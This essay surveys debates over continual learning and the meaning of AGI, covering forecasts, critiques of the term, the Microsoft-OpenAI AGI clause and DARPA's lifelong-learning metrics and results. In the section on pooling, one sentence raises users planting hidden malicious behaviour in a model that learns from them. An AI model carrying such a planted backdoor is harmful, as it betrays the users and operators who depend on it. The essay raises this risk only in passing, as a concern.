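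Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gives learning a bigger role. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and suggested that a human being is a strong learner and not a finished AGI. Patel defines AGI as a system that could completely automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs. No human could do all those jobs, but a bright teenager could learn a great many of them, and on Sutskever's view that is the kind of machine to build. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thinks the age of scaling ended around 2025 and another age of research is beginning, so he is unlikely to share Lambert's faith in scale.

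Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants machines to learn from raw experience instead of from what people have written. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build such agents. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they explain their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs about it are approximations that need constant updating. If they are right, no amount of training beforehand could be enough, and even a very capable agent would have to keep learning. Sutton thinks that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and that the ideas behind his continual backpropagation algorithm can cure catastrophic forgetting.

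The hypothesis is easy to believe about a city or a business, where prices and people change all the time. It shows that an agent has to keep updating something, but that could be a notebook rather than its weights. Sutton and Javed need a further argument, such as Patel's saxophone example, to show that the weights have to change.

Sutton and Javed would probably also disagree with Patel about how a machine should practise. One of Patel's ideas is for a model to build a simulation of its workplace and rehearse there, which he calls "dreaming". He points to EfficientZero, a program that would likely beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game if both had two hours to play it. For each step in the real game, it played dozens of simulated games. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". If no simulator can match the world, a model rehearsing in its own simulation may just get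 better at handling the simulation's errors. Patel admits that the world is much harder to simulate than a game and calls the idea speculative.

### How soon, and how suddenly?

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week, including finding receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would.

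Zvi was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates, expecting faster progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the AI 2027 scenario, roughly agreed with Patel about the taxes but put even odds on humanlike learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer first, and then to speed up research so much that an idea that would otherwise have come in 2032 arrives in 2028. Patel thinks it very implausible that an automated researcher could solve the problem without having the learning abilities of a child. He may be dismissing the possibility too quickly, because researchers already pass on much of what they know in written papers, so research may depend less on practice than playing the saxophone does. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had a simpler reason for doubt, which is that limits like this one can seem fundamental until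 someone finds a trick that removes them.

In June 2025, Patel expected an abrupt change once AI could keep learning. Copies of one model would work across the economy and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job at once. It might soon amount to a superintelligence, even without further improvements to the algorithms. Patel thus expected lifelong learning and general AI to arrive almost together, whereas Siegelmann had expected lifelong learning soon and general AI much later.

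Six months later, Patel expected continual learning to develop more gradually. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 did impressively in 2020 and which researchers are still improving. He expected a company to release a partial version of continual learning, probably in 2026, and rivals to copy it soon after. Human-level learning might take another five to ten years, which fits his earlier date of 2032, and he expected AGI in the next decade or two. He no longer expected runaway gains for the first company to achieve continual learning.

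Pooling may also be slow. Greenblatt warned that efficient learning might need a lot of computing power. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, Patel himself says that merging many separately updated models may be harder than updating one. He also asks how a company would stop users from planting hidden malicious behaviour in a model that learns from all of them. Some customers may not want models trained on their business, although he thinks AI companies will try to persuade them with discounts or better models.

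In 2025, Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models, but by June 2026 he no longer thought their architecture was the main obstacle. One method he finds promising trains a model to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has the experience of a long session. He imagined an AI at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and, if it gets a thumbs up, has its lessons distilled into the base model. He presents this as a possibility and gives no odds. An early version in 2027 wouldn't conflict with his bet on 2032, which requires learning as good as a person's.

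He also changed his mind about competition. In December he thought rivals would quickly catch up with any company that took the lead. By August he expected the best model to attract the most users, learn the most from them and pull further ahead. Customers would find it hard to switch, because it would be like firing an employee who had spent months getting to know the business. The two predictions are compatible, since a leader could improve faster even if rivals copied its methods, but he clearly now thinks being first matters more. His view of written notes hasn't changed, and he repeated the saxophone example in August.

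### Is lasting learning necessary for general AI, or enough for it?

The ability to keep learning is necessary under Patel's definition of general AI if he is right that most jobs depend on things people pick up at work. Sutton would also call it necessary, because the world keeps changing. Lambert disagrees, since he already calls today's systems AGI even though they can't keep learning. Zvi is in between, treating lasting learning as very useful but not a precondition for other progress. He thinks models stuck at roughly the level of 2025 could still transform the economy as people reorganized their work around them.

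Few people who hold this view think continual learning would be enough for general AI. Hassabis lists two other gaps. Patel came close to calling continual learning sufficient when he wrote about copies of an AI pooling their knowledge, but in December he expected to be saying in 2030 that AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z". He admits that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. People also once thought that AI was missing general understanding, in-context learning and reasoning. AI got better at each, but jobs stayed hard to automate. Patel takes this to show that work involves more than he had realised, but it is also a reason to be less confident that continual learning is the missing ability.

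Models that learn from use already exist. Patel describes Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and keeps updating from the ones they accept, but it learns a single objective from more than 400 million requests a day. He estimates that language models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. He therefore wants continual learning to include learning a lot from very little data. A model that only kept updating, at today's efficiency, would be no use to the biologist, who will see far fewer than 400 million slides.

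## The view that general AI is a label, not a target

Lambert says AGI is already here, while Patel expects it to take another decade or two, partly because they define it differently. Some researchers think such disagreements recur because the term itself is faulty, but their criticisms vary widely in strength. One is that "general intelligence" has no coherent meaning. Another is that general AI is a poor goal or basis for planning, even if the term means something. Other critics say it has become a brand, and the heads of two leading AI companies have also had doubts about the term.

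### General at what?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until the speaker adds several details. It is a bit like "this village is closer", which is incomplete until someone says closer to what. The speaker has to specify a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, time, practice and outside tools. Majumdar writes the complete claim as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), where *A* is the system and the other letters stand for those four details in order.

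The system then has to meet nine conditions. The breadth condition requires it to reach a pass mark *θ* with probability at least 1 − *δ* on a task drawn at random from the distribution, so *δ* is the highest failure rate that people will tolerate. Other conditions require the system to learn a new task with limited practice, to benefit from earlier tasks when it meets new ones, and to estimate how likely it is to succeed.

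A small example shows why the distribution matters. Suppose an office has only two kinds of job, writing code and answering complaints. System A scores 95 out of 100 on code and 50 on complaints, while system B scores 75 on both. If a share *w* of the jobs is code, A's average is 95*w* + 50(1 − *w*), and B's is always 75.

| Mix of jobs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% code, 20% complaints | 86 | 75 |
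| 30% code, 70% complaints | 63.5 | 75 |

The ranking of the two systems reverses when code makes up about 56% of the work, although neither system has changed. Whether a system meets the condition for breadth also depends on the office. If the pass mark is 70 and the office tolerates failure on up to a quarter of its jobs, A passes in the first office, where it fails on 20% of them, but not in the second. The budget can also change the ranking. If A could score 80 on complaints when given twice as long to read each customer's file, it would average 84.5 in the second office and overtake B again.

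This argument works only because each system is better than the other at one of the jobs. If A beat B at both, no mix of work could put B ahead. The argument is therefore strongest when systems are good at some tasks and bad at others, as today's are, and it would weaken if one system became better than its rivals at everything.

Judging each system on its worst task would avoid the need to choose a mix, and B would then win in every office, by 75 to 50. Majumdar rejects this method because a critic could give any system a low score by adding one very hard task to the list.

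Some of his stronger conclusions need more care. He claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. But his proof, which mixes a share *η* of a task the system fails into the original distribution, requires *η* to be larger than *δ*. Suppose the limit is 5% failures and a system fails on 2% of tasks. Moving 1% of the weight onto a task it can't do raises its failures to about 3%, still within the limit. Only a system already close to the limit is as fragile as he suggests, just as a small change to an exam would fail only a student who had barely passed.

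He also uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computer programs can decide about other programs. He argues that it implies no program could read the description of any system and always tell correctly whether it is AGI. He thinks this undermines plans for AI that improves itself by certifying that each successor is general. But engineers rarely need an infallible certificate. Rice's theorem applies to banking software too, and banks test theirs and accept some risk.

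Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without these details are undefined rather than false. That seems right about Huang's post in September, which gave none of them. Majumdar also calls AGI timelines a category error, which goes too far, because a forecaster can supply the details, just as we can measure a speed once we say what it is relative to. For example, the question about 99% of paid tasks in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues specified most of the details, though not the budget.

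### Are people general?

One way to fill in the missing details is to define general AI as AI that can do what people can do. Majumdar objects that people differ too much from each other to serve as a standard. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, objects that people aren't general either.

He and his co-authors make this argument in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player of all time. They conclude that Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, only good for a human, because programmers can now easily write a program that plays far better than he does. People find walking easy and chess hard because evolution prepared them for walking. According to the paper, they think their intelligence is general because they can't perceive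 their own blind spots.

Demis Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. Hassabis argued that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that with realistic amounts people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

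They are right that people can handle only a sliver of possible problems, but it doesn't follow that people lack general intelligence in the sense most researchers care about. The Carlsen example is about skill, not breadth, and Musser also separates the two. Someone who plays chess badly but can cook, argue with a landlord and learn to drive has plenty of breadth. Most of the problems people can't handle, such as memorising a random table of a trillion numbers, are also of no interest to anyone. Intelligence can be called general without covering every problem, just as a doctor can be called a general practitioner without being able to treat every illness.

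The paper answers this kind of reply by arguing that semantics matters a great deal when a whole field is choosing its final goal. It argues that researchers who believe people are general will set out to imitate people, and that this aim is too modest. This may well be true, but then the complaint is that the concept misleads researchers, and a concept has to mean something to mislead them.

They also argue that a specialist will typically beat a generalist at the specialist's own task, and sum this up by saying that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the one that folds our laundry. They base this partly on the "no free lunch" theorem of 1997, by which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. However, that average includes huge numbers of problems with no pattern, and a general AI would only have to cope with the world as it is. AlphaFold is better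 evidence for their argument, because the program made dramatic gains in predicting protein shapes as a result of being designed for that one task.

But a general system can use specialised ones. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system could match a specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each request to the right one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising AI hype, give another example in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025). Language models are mediocre at chess, but one that can use the internet and run code could download a chess program and win. An employer with such a system would not care much that the skill came from another program.

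### Aiming at adaptation instead

LeCun and his co-authors want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this if it could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They argue that defining AGI by what a system can already do would require testing an endless list of tasks, whereas speed of learning is a single quantity.

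They think the most promising route is to let systems learn from raw data without human labels and build "world models", internal models of how the world behaves that a system can use for planning. They are less hopeful about systems that generate one word after another, because errors accumulate. In LeCun's formula, if each step goes wrong with probability *e*, all *n* steps go right with probability (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*, which is about 37% for a 1% error rate and 100 steps. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. A programming agent that runs tests on its own code can find and fix errors, so the formula underestimates its chance of success.

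Speed of learning doesn't seem to avoid the problem in the office example. One system might pick up a new programming language in an hour but need months to recognise macrophages on the slides of Patel's biologist, and another might do the reverse. Which of them adapts faster depends on how much weight each skill gets. The definition restricts the tasks outside human reach to those with "utility", a term the paper openly leaves undefined. Majumdar found the same gap in AGI. The definition also still uses people as a yardstick, since the system has to beat people at whatever people can do.

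The replacement term, too, is already acquiring rival definitions. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, also wants the field to aim at adaptation, but measures it by how few settings a human has to choose for the system.

Even so, the proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues has an advantage over a definition based on breadth. A system could meet many definitions of AGI by knowing an enormous amount by the end of training, but it would score well on speed of learning only if it could learn something new. That ability is much closer to what Patel finds missing. From his point of view, the proposal's main weakness is that it measures how fast a system learns but not how long it keeps the skill, so a model that mastered a task within one session and then lost the skill could score very well.

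### A goal, or a finish line?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) mainly argues that a concept can be coherent and still be a bad goal. They describe six "traps" that they think AGI makes worse. For example, a shared word makes researchers think they agree on a goal when they don't, and choices about what society should value are presented as technical ones.

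The trap called "generality debt" is probably the most useful for an engineer to know about. Developers who describe a product as general can put off deciding what it is for, but someone has to decide later, at greater cost. The paper also cites the point that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which is hard if its makers advertise it for everything. The paper recommends pursuing many specific goals, spreading computing power more evenly among them, and giving other disciplines and the people affected by AI more say in choosing them.

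The authors agree that every important word is vague, so saying this is a poor reply to them. They note that researchers also dispute what "privacy" and "fairness" mean, and that disagreement over privacy can be useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. They also say that "health", like "intelligence", has value judgements built into it. The comparison with health is encouraging for defenders of AGI, because medicine makes progress without an exact definition of perfect health. It can do so because doctors have specific health targets, such as lower blood pressure or survival five years after a cancer diagnosis.

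AGI could likewise be a label for a set of abilities that researchers measure separately. People have long described it by listing abilities. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Several groups have since proposed more careful lists, with scores.

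Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a better account of AGI that avoids the traps. They still prefer to drop AGI as a goal, partly because people value it as a unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word has attracted so much hype that no definition, however careful, can protect it. The first reason seems weak if AGI is defined as a bundle of separately tested abilities, because that is already a set of goals. The second is stronger, and OpenAI's launch of Astra, where its president called AGI a "spiritual concept", illustrates their concern.

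The paper lacks evidence of how much harm the goal itself does. Some of its examples of harm involve photo software that mislabelled Black people and programs that predict crime, whose makers weren't trying to build general AI. Benchmark chasing and weak experiments are also common in research on narrow systems. Researchers can also aim for general AI and still choose specific goals. AlphaFold, the main example of specialisation, came from DeepMind, a company that set out to build general AI.

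Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a different use of the term, as a milestone. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a milestone for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see from the explosion that the project had succeeded, and because the effects on the war and on world politics were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They think businesses will take decades to absorb general-purpose AI, as they did with electricity and computers, and that a company's announcement of AGI shouldn't change what businesses or governments do.

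They also explain why better definitions won't make it clear when general AI has been reached. Some definitions, like the one in OpenAI's charter, are about a system's effects, which depend on the world as much as on the system. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if society won't let it run large experiments on people, however capable it is. Other definitions concern what goes on inside the system, such as whether it really understands, which is very hard to observe. The rest rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making the system more useful at work.

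The launch of Astra in September 2026 bore out their claim that the arrival of AGI would not be obvious. Brockman suggested that the AGI era had begun, but reporters still had to ask him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, whereas nobody had to ask whether the bomb had gone off. It is too early to judge their prediction that the effects will be slow. Interest rates barely moved, which fits the prediction, but a few weeks of data are weak evidence about changes expected to take decades. Even someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 could agree that "AGI" is a bad trigger for action.

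The authors concede that they could be wrong about whether AI will cause sudden change by speeding up AI research without limit, and they want early warning systems for this. They add that the usual definitions of AGI don't identify this ability, since a system might count as AGI but be nowhere near improving itself, or be close to improving itself without counting as AGI. Todd made a similar point about uneven abilities. It therefore makes more sense for a government to watch for that ability than to wait for AGI.

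AGI is therefore more useful as a direction for research than as an event to plan around. A north-star goal can guide research without a finish line, but the lack of one is a serious problem for any law, investment or contract that takes effect on the day AGI arrives.

### The $100 billion definition

When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a declaration of AGI would have no practical implications, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its biggest backer, was an important exception. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording over the years. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Because announcing AGI would benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, the companies needed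 a more exact definition of AGI than the charter's.

According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This threshold is easier to check than "economically valuable work", but it in effect measures whether OpenAI could pay those investors in full, which has little to do with intelligence. A narrow system that was very good at placing adverts might meet it, and a system that could do any office job might fall short if rivals sold the same thing for almost nothing.

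In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. A panel helps with the conflict of interest, but the experts would still have needed a definition to apply. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed.

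Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause. Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". A news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, puts the share at 20%. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing.

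Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. They first defined AGI by a profit figure, then left the decision to a panel, and then took AGI out of the deal. They may have had other reasons for removing it, since Microsoft says both sides wanted more predictability. But a payment that depends on AGI is unpredictable because nobody knows when AGI has arrived, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

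### Is it just a brand?

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has doubted the term "AGI" for years. Foundation Capital's *Decoding AGI* reports that he called it "ridiculous and meaningless" and apologised for popularising it two days before the company's board briefly fired him in 2023. In August 2025 he told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term". Amodei avoids the term and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he describes as AI that can, among other things, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and direct experiments.

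Altman and Amodei are unhappy with the label, but they still have a target, and neither seems to doubt that the technology is coming. Altman complained in 2023 that there would be no milestone everyone agreed on, and Amodei changed the name to make his predictions more precise.

OpenAI nevertheless returned to the label when it launched Astra. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes Brockman on AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The newsletter also found that the launch materials left out OpenAI's results on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Of the tests OpenAI runs, GDPval is the closest to the charter's definition. The newsletter grants that leaving out the results doesn't rule out Astra being AGI, and that even a high score wouldn't have proved it. But a company that wanted people to check its claim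 would have started with GDPval. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which looks fair for this launch.

Companies' use of "general AI" as a label doesn't show that the term is empty, because they have an incentive to attach an impressive word to whatever they sell, whether or not the word means anything. To find out if the term is empty, you have to ask what someone means by it and whether that meaning holds up. Majumdar did ask, and found a concept that needs several details filled in before anyone can use it.

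Siegelmann's view doesn't depend on the claim that general AI is incoherent, which is the weakest of the complaints. She accepted that there was an idea behind the term, since she called it almost a branding "for a very general idea". She also said that general AI wasn't close, which would make little sense if there were nothing to be close to. She was claiming only that people use the term as a brand for something very broad. She offered no evidence about marketing and was speaking a year before Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, but OpenAI's later conduct fits her description well.

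The quip isn't a reason to work on lifelong learning instead. She also needs something like Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument that specific goals serve research better than one grand goal. Lifelong learning is more specific than general AI, but anyone measuring it still has to choose which tasks a system should learn, in what order and with how much practice. Different choices could reverse the ranking of two such systems, as happened with the two in the office.

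## The view that lifelong learning is the goal to measure

Siegelmann was running DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) programme when she told the Prague conference that lifelong learning was well defined and within reach. The programme has since ended, and the team that tested its systems has published the scores. Her claims about theory, nature, measurement and timing are therefore much easier to check than most of the other claims made there.

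### What DARPA wanted

In *Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M)*, her slides for a DARPA summit a month before the conference, Siegelmann asked for a car that gets better on snowy roads each time it drives on them, and a plane that learns to fly more safely and efficiently. She thought existing systems couldn't do this because they were "frozen after preparation phase".

Pilly (2019), in slides with the same title, explains what this meant for a fleet of self-driving cars. When a car met something new, such as a diversion into the oncoming lane, either a person took over or the car crashed. Engineers then retrained the model using a log of the event, checked that it could still do everything else, and sent out an update several weeks later. (Pilly worked at HRL Laboratories, one of the groups that DARPA paid.)

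DARPA announced L2M in 2017 and divided it into two technical areas. Teams in one area built complete learning systems and their components. Teams in the other studied how animals learn, so that engineers could turn the mechanisms into algorithms. By March 2019 the programme supported 30 groups, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019).

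Siegelmann's slides list five core capabilities. The system should learn on the job, reuse old skills without forgetting them, choose what to perceive according to its mission, decide when to learn and when to leave its knowledge alone, and behave correctly even as it changes. This list is much more specific than the term "general AI", but it isn't yet a test.

### Does lifelong learning need a new theory of computing?

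When Siegelmann said that researchers already knew the theoretical foundation, she probably meant her own work from the 1990s. Pilly credits her with the statement that "Super-Turing is the foundation of Lifelong Learning Machines".

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a person who calculates by following fixed rules. Given enough time and memory, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. Siegelmann studied recurrent neural networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs and so can compute for as many steps as they need. UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation*, an account of the work from her laboratory, explains that such a network can do exactly what a Turing machine can if its weights are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), and more if they can be any real numbers, including ones whose digits never end or repeat. With real-number weights, it can even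 solve a problem that no Turing machine can, the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop.

The extra power comes from the digits. Suppose we number all possible programs and write a decimal whose *n*th digit is 1 if program *n* eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. If the decimal begins 0.1101, then programs 1, 2 and 4 stop and program 3 doesn't. The number is well defined, but no program can work out all its digits. A network that has it as a weight can determine whether program *n* stops by shifting the digits along until it reaches the *n*th.

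The gain is smaller if the network has to answer in a reasonable time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Networks with rational weights can then solve the problems in the class P, and networks with real weights can solve those in a larger class, P/poly. A machine for P/poly is given extra information for each question length, and there doesn't have to be a way to compute that information.

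The logician Martin Davis (2002) thought the non-computable outputs came entirely from the crib sheet. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he called Siegelmann's work "quite misleading" and summarized it as "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." He also said that infinitely precise numbers of this kind had nothing to do with the physics working physicists do.

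Costa (2002) replied on the same list that the inputs were finite and ordinary. He said the interesting result was the exact match with P/poly when time is limited, and he didn't claim that anyone could build such a computer. Davis answered that the weights are in effect inputs, even though Siegelmann doesn't call them that.

Costa is right that the theorem is exact, but Davis has the better argument about machines. An engineer would have to find the special weight before the network could use it, and finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. And a weight accurate to 16 digits would hold only 16 of the answers.

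Siegelmann has also studied networks that don't need an infinitely precise weight. One has rational weights and a coin that comes up 1 with probability *p*, where *p* can be any real number. The neurons receive only the results of the flips, but the network is still more powerful than a Turing machine, with a power between P and P/poly. However, the answers are now stored in the coin's probability instead of in a weight. Costa and Leong (2013) name the same two sources of infinity in such networks, real-valued weights and real-valued probabilities. Reading the answers from a coin is also very slow, because halving the error in an estimate of *p* takes four times as many flips. Getting 20 binary digits would take about 4²⁰ flips, or roughly a trillion.

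Younger (2017) describes tests that he and his colleagues ran on OpticARNN, a physical machine based on her model, to verify that it was super-Turing. Such tests probably cannot settle the matter. As Davis argued in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, no finite amount of data can show that a sequence is non-computable, because some ordinary program could always have produced the same data.

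Siegelmann's later work is closer to lifelong learning because it concerns networks whose weights change. Cabessa and Siegelmann proved in *Evolving Recurrent Neural Networks are Super-Turing* that such networks are as powerful as networks with fixed real weights. Their 2014 paper, *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended this result to networks whose connections also change. They found that once the weights could change, allowing them to be real numbers added no further power.

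This does not prove that learning can do more than a fixed program, because a computer can carry out any change to the weights that follows a rule in a program. The extra power must therefore come from changes that no program could produce, so Davis's objection applies here too.

Siegelmann (2013), in *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity*, writes that Turing computation "has no ability to learn or adapt to new situations". In her slides, Turing machines change their output in response to input, while super-Turing machines change their program. But the standard training step is an ordinary program that changes a network in response to data. Developers can switch this step off when they release a product or leave it running. The difference between a frozen system and a learning one is important, but both run on the same kind of computer.

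She could reply, correctly, that a machine in the field receives information from the world that its programmers never had. Sutton and Javed make much the same point with their big world hypothesis. But an ordinary computer with a camera receives that information too. The theory also doesn't explain how to update a network without ruining what it knows, which engineers need to understand. The L2M test team wrote in 2023 that the theory of which sequences of tasks a system can learn was "still developing", so the claim that researchers already knew the theoretical foundation is poorly supported.

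### What the teams took from nature

Her claim that "we know how nature does it" has more behind it. L2M teams worked with several mechanisms that biologists had already described. According to DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018), these included:

- The brain's two memory systems. The hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly, and a team at the University of California, Irvine, wanted a machine that would compare new inputs with existing memories in a similar way.
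- Regeneration in animals such as salamanders, which a Tufts University team hoped to use for robots that change their structure as their surroundings change.
- Memory reconsolidation, in which a brain reworks an old memory when it recalls it. A University of Wyoming team wanted a system that would use context to find stored memories and combine them with new sensory input.

HRL Laboratories copied the first of these most directly. Its system replays old experiences mixed in with recent ones, so that new learning doesn't overwrite the old. Pilly calls this a car that dreams when parked. In one test, a network learned to predict the next frame in six Atari games, one game after another. Its error on old games rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it. But predicting what a game will look like is easier than playing it well, and six games are far fewer tasks than lifelong learning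 would involve.

HRL also tried selective plasticity, which makes some connections harder to change than others. The system used a signal from the network's goal to identify the neurons that mattered for an old task, then protected the connections between them.

A University of Southern California team built a robotic limb with tendons like an animal's. It taught itself a walking task after five minutes of "unstructured play", in which it moved at random and learned how its own body responded. It could also recover when something upset its balance. DARPA called this a significant advance towards lifelong learning. The limb learned quickly from little experience, an ability Patel finds lacking in language models, but it learned only one task, so the result doesn't show whether it would forget that task while learning another.

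Biologists know many of the mechanisms behind lifelong learning, and some of them help machines. But a brain uses all these mechanisms at once, and nobody has shown how they fit together. DARPA devoted half of the programme's structure to exploring biological mechanisms, which suggests that researchers did not yet understand them.

### Five scores

*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) explains how L2M measured its systems. Its main authors worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. A system's lifetime consists of learning blocks, in which it practises one task, and evaluation blocks, which test it with its learning switched off. For comparison, the researchers also train a "single-task expert", a system of the same kind that practises only one task.

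Suppose a system learns tennis and then badminton, and is scored out of 100 at each. At the start it scores 10 at badminton. After learning tennis, it scores 80 at tennis and 30 at badminton, which it still hasn't practised. Then it learns badminton, and its tennis score falls to 60.

Forward transfer is the effect that learning one task has on a later one. New and colleagues calculate it with a formula they call the contrast, which divides the difference between two scores by their sum. For badminton, this is (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5. Backward transfer is the effect on an earlier task, so for tennis it is (60 − 80)/(60 + 80), or about −0.14. They prefer the contrast to a simple ratio because a ratio can't be calculated when the first score is zero.

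Performance maintenance measures forgetting over the system's whole lifetime. It compares each later test of a task with the test right after the system last practised it, and averages the differences. For tennis, the only difference so far is 60 − 80 = −20. If the system then learned squash and scored 66 at tennis afterwards, the differences would be −20 and −14, averaging −17.

The other two scores compare the system with the expert. If the system averages 60 during its badminton practice and an expert with the same amount of practice averages 50, relative performance is 60/50 = 1.2. Suppose the system also reaches its best score of 90 after 4,000 games, while the expert reaches its best score of 100 after 8,000. Sample efficiency is the ratio of the best scores multiplied by the ratio of the practice times, or (90/100) × (8,000/4,000) = 1.8.

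| Score | Formula | Example | Lifelong learning if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | average of (later test − test after last practice) | −20 | above 0 |
| Forward transfer | (after − before)/(after + before), on a task not yet practised | 0.5 | above 0 |
| Backward transfer | the same, on a task already learned | −0.14 | above 0 |
| Relative performance | sum of system's practice scores / sum of expert's | 1.2 | above 1 |
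| Sample efficiency | (system's best / expert's best) × (expert's practice / system's practice) | 1.8 | above 1 |

This system transfers skills well and learns fast, but it forgets. A single score would hide that, or depend on how much weight someone gave to forgetting.

### Five teams in simulated worlds

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) applied these scores to five systems from the programme. It reported transfer as ratios because they are easier to read, so the threshold for transfer becomes 1. The tennis player would score 3 for forward transfer and 0.75 for backward transfer.

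The table gives average scores for one version of each system.

| Team and simulated task | Maintenance | Forward | Backward | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pennsylvania: finding objects in homes | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne: recognising objects from a drone | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| HRL: driving | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
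| Argonne: exploring and foraging | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI: StarCraft II | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |

The University of Pennsylvania's team trained a simulated robot to find things such as a chair or a sink in realistic homes. The team first gave the system rewards of its own in addition to those for success, hoping this would help it reuse knowledge. Instead the system forgot badly, with a maintenance score of −60.1. The team then switched to a method designed to prevent forgetting, which raised the score to −14.0 and, after more tuning, to 4.4. The final system still learned less well than systems that each practised a single search.

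In a separate experiment, the same team compared two ways of learning to classify household objects. The first had a sample efficiency of 3.40 and a maintenance score of −20.81, while the second had 1.61 and −0.44. The team chose to develop the second because it was more stable. Baker and colleagues see a trade-off here between learning quickly and learning robustly. They found some support for it across all the systems, but the correlation between sample efficiency and maintenance was weak (−0.25), so a system that is good at both may well be possible.

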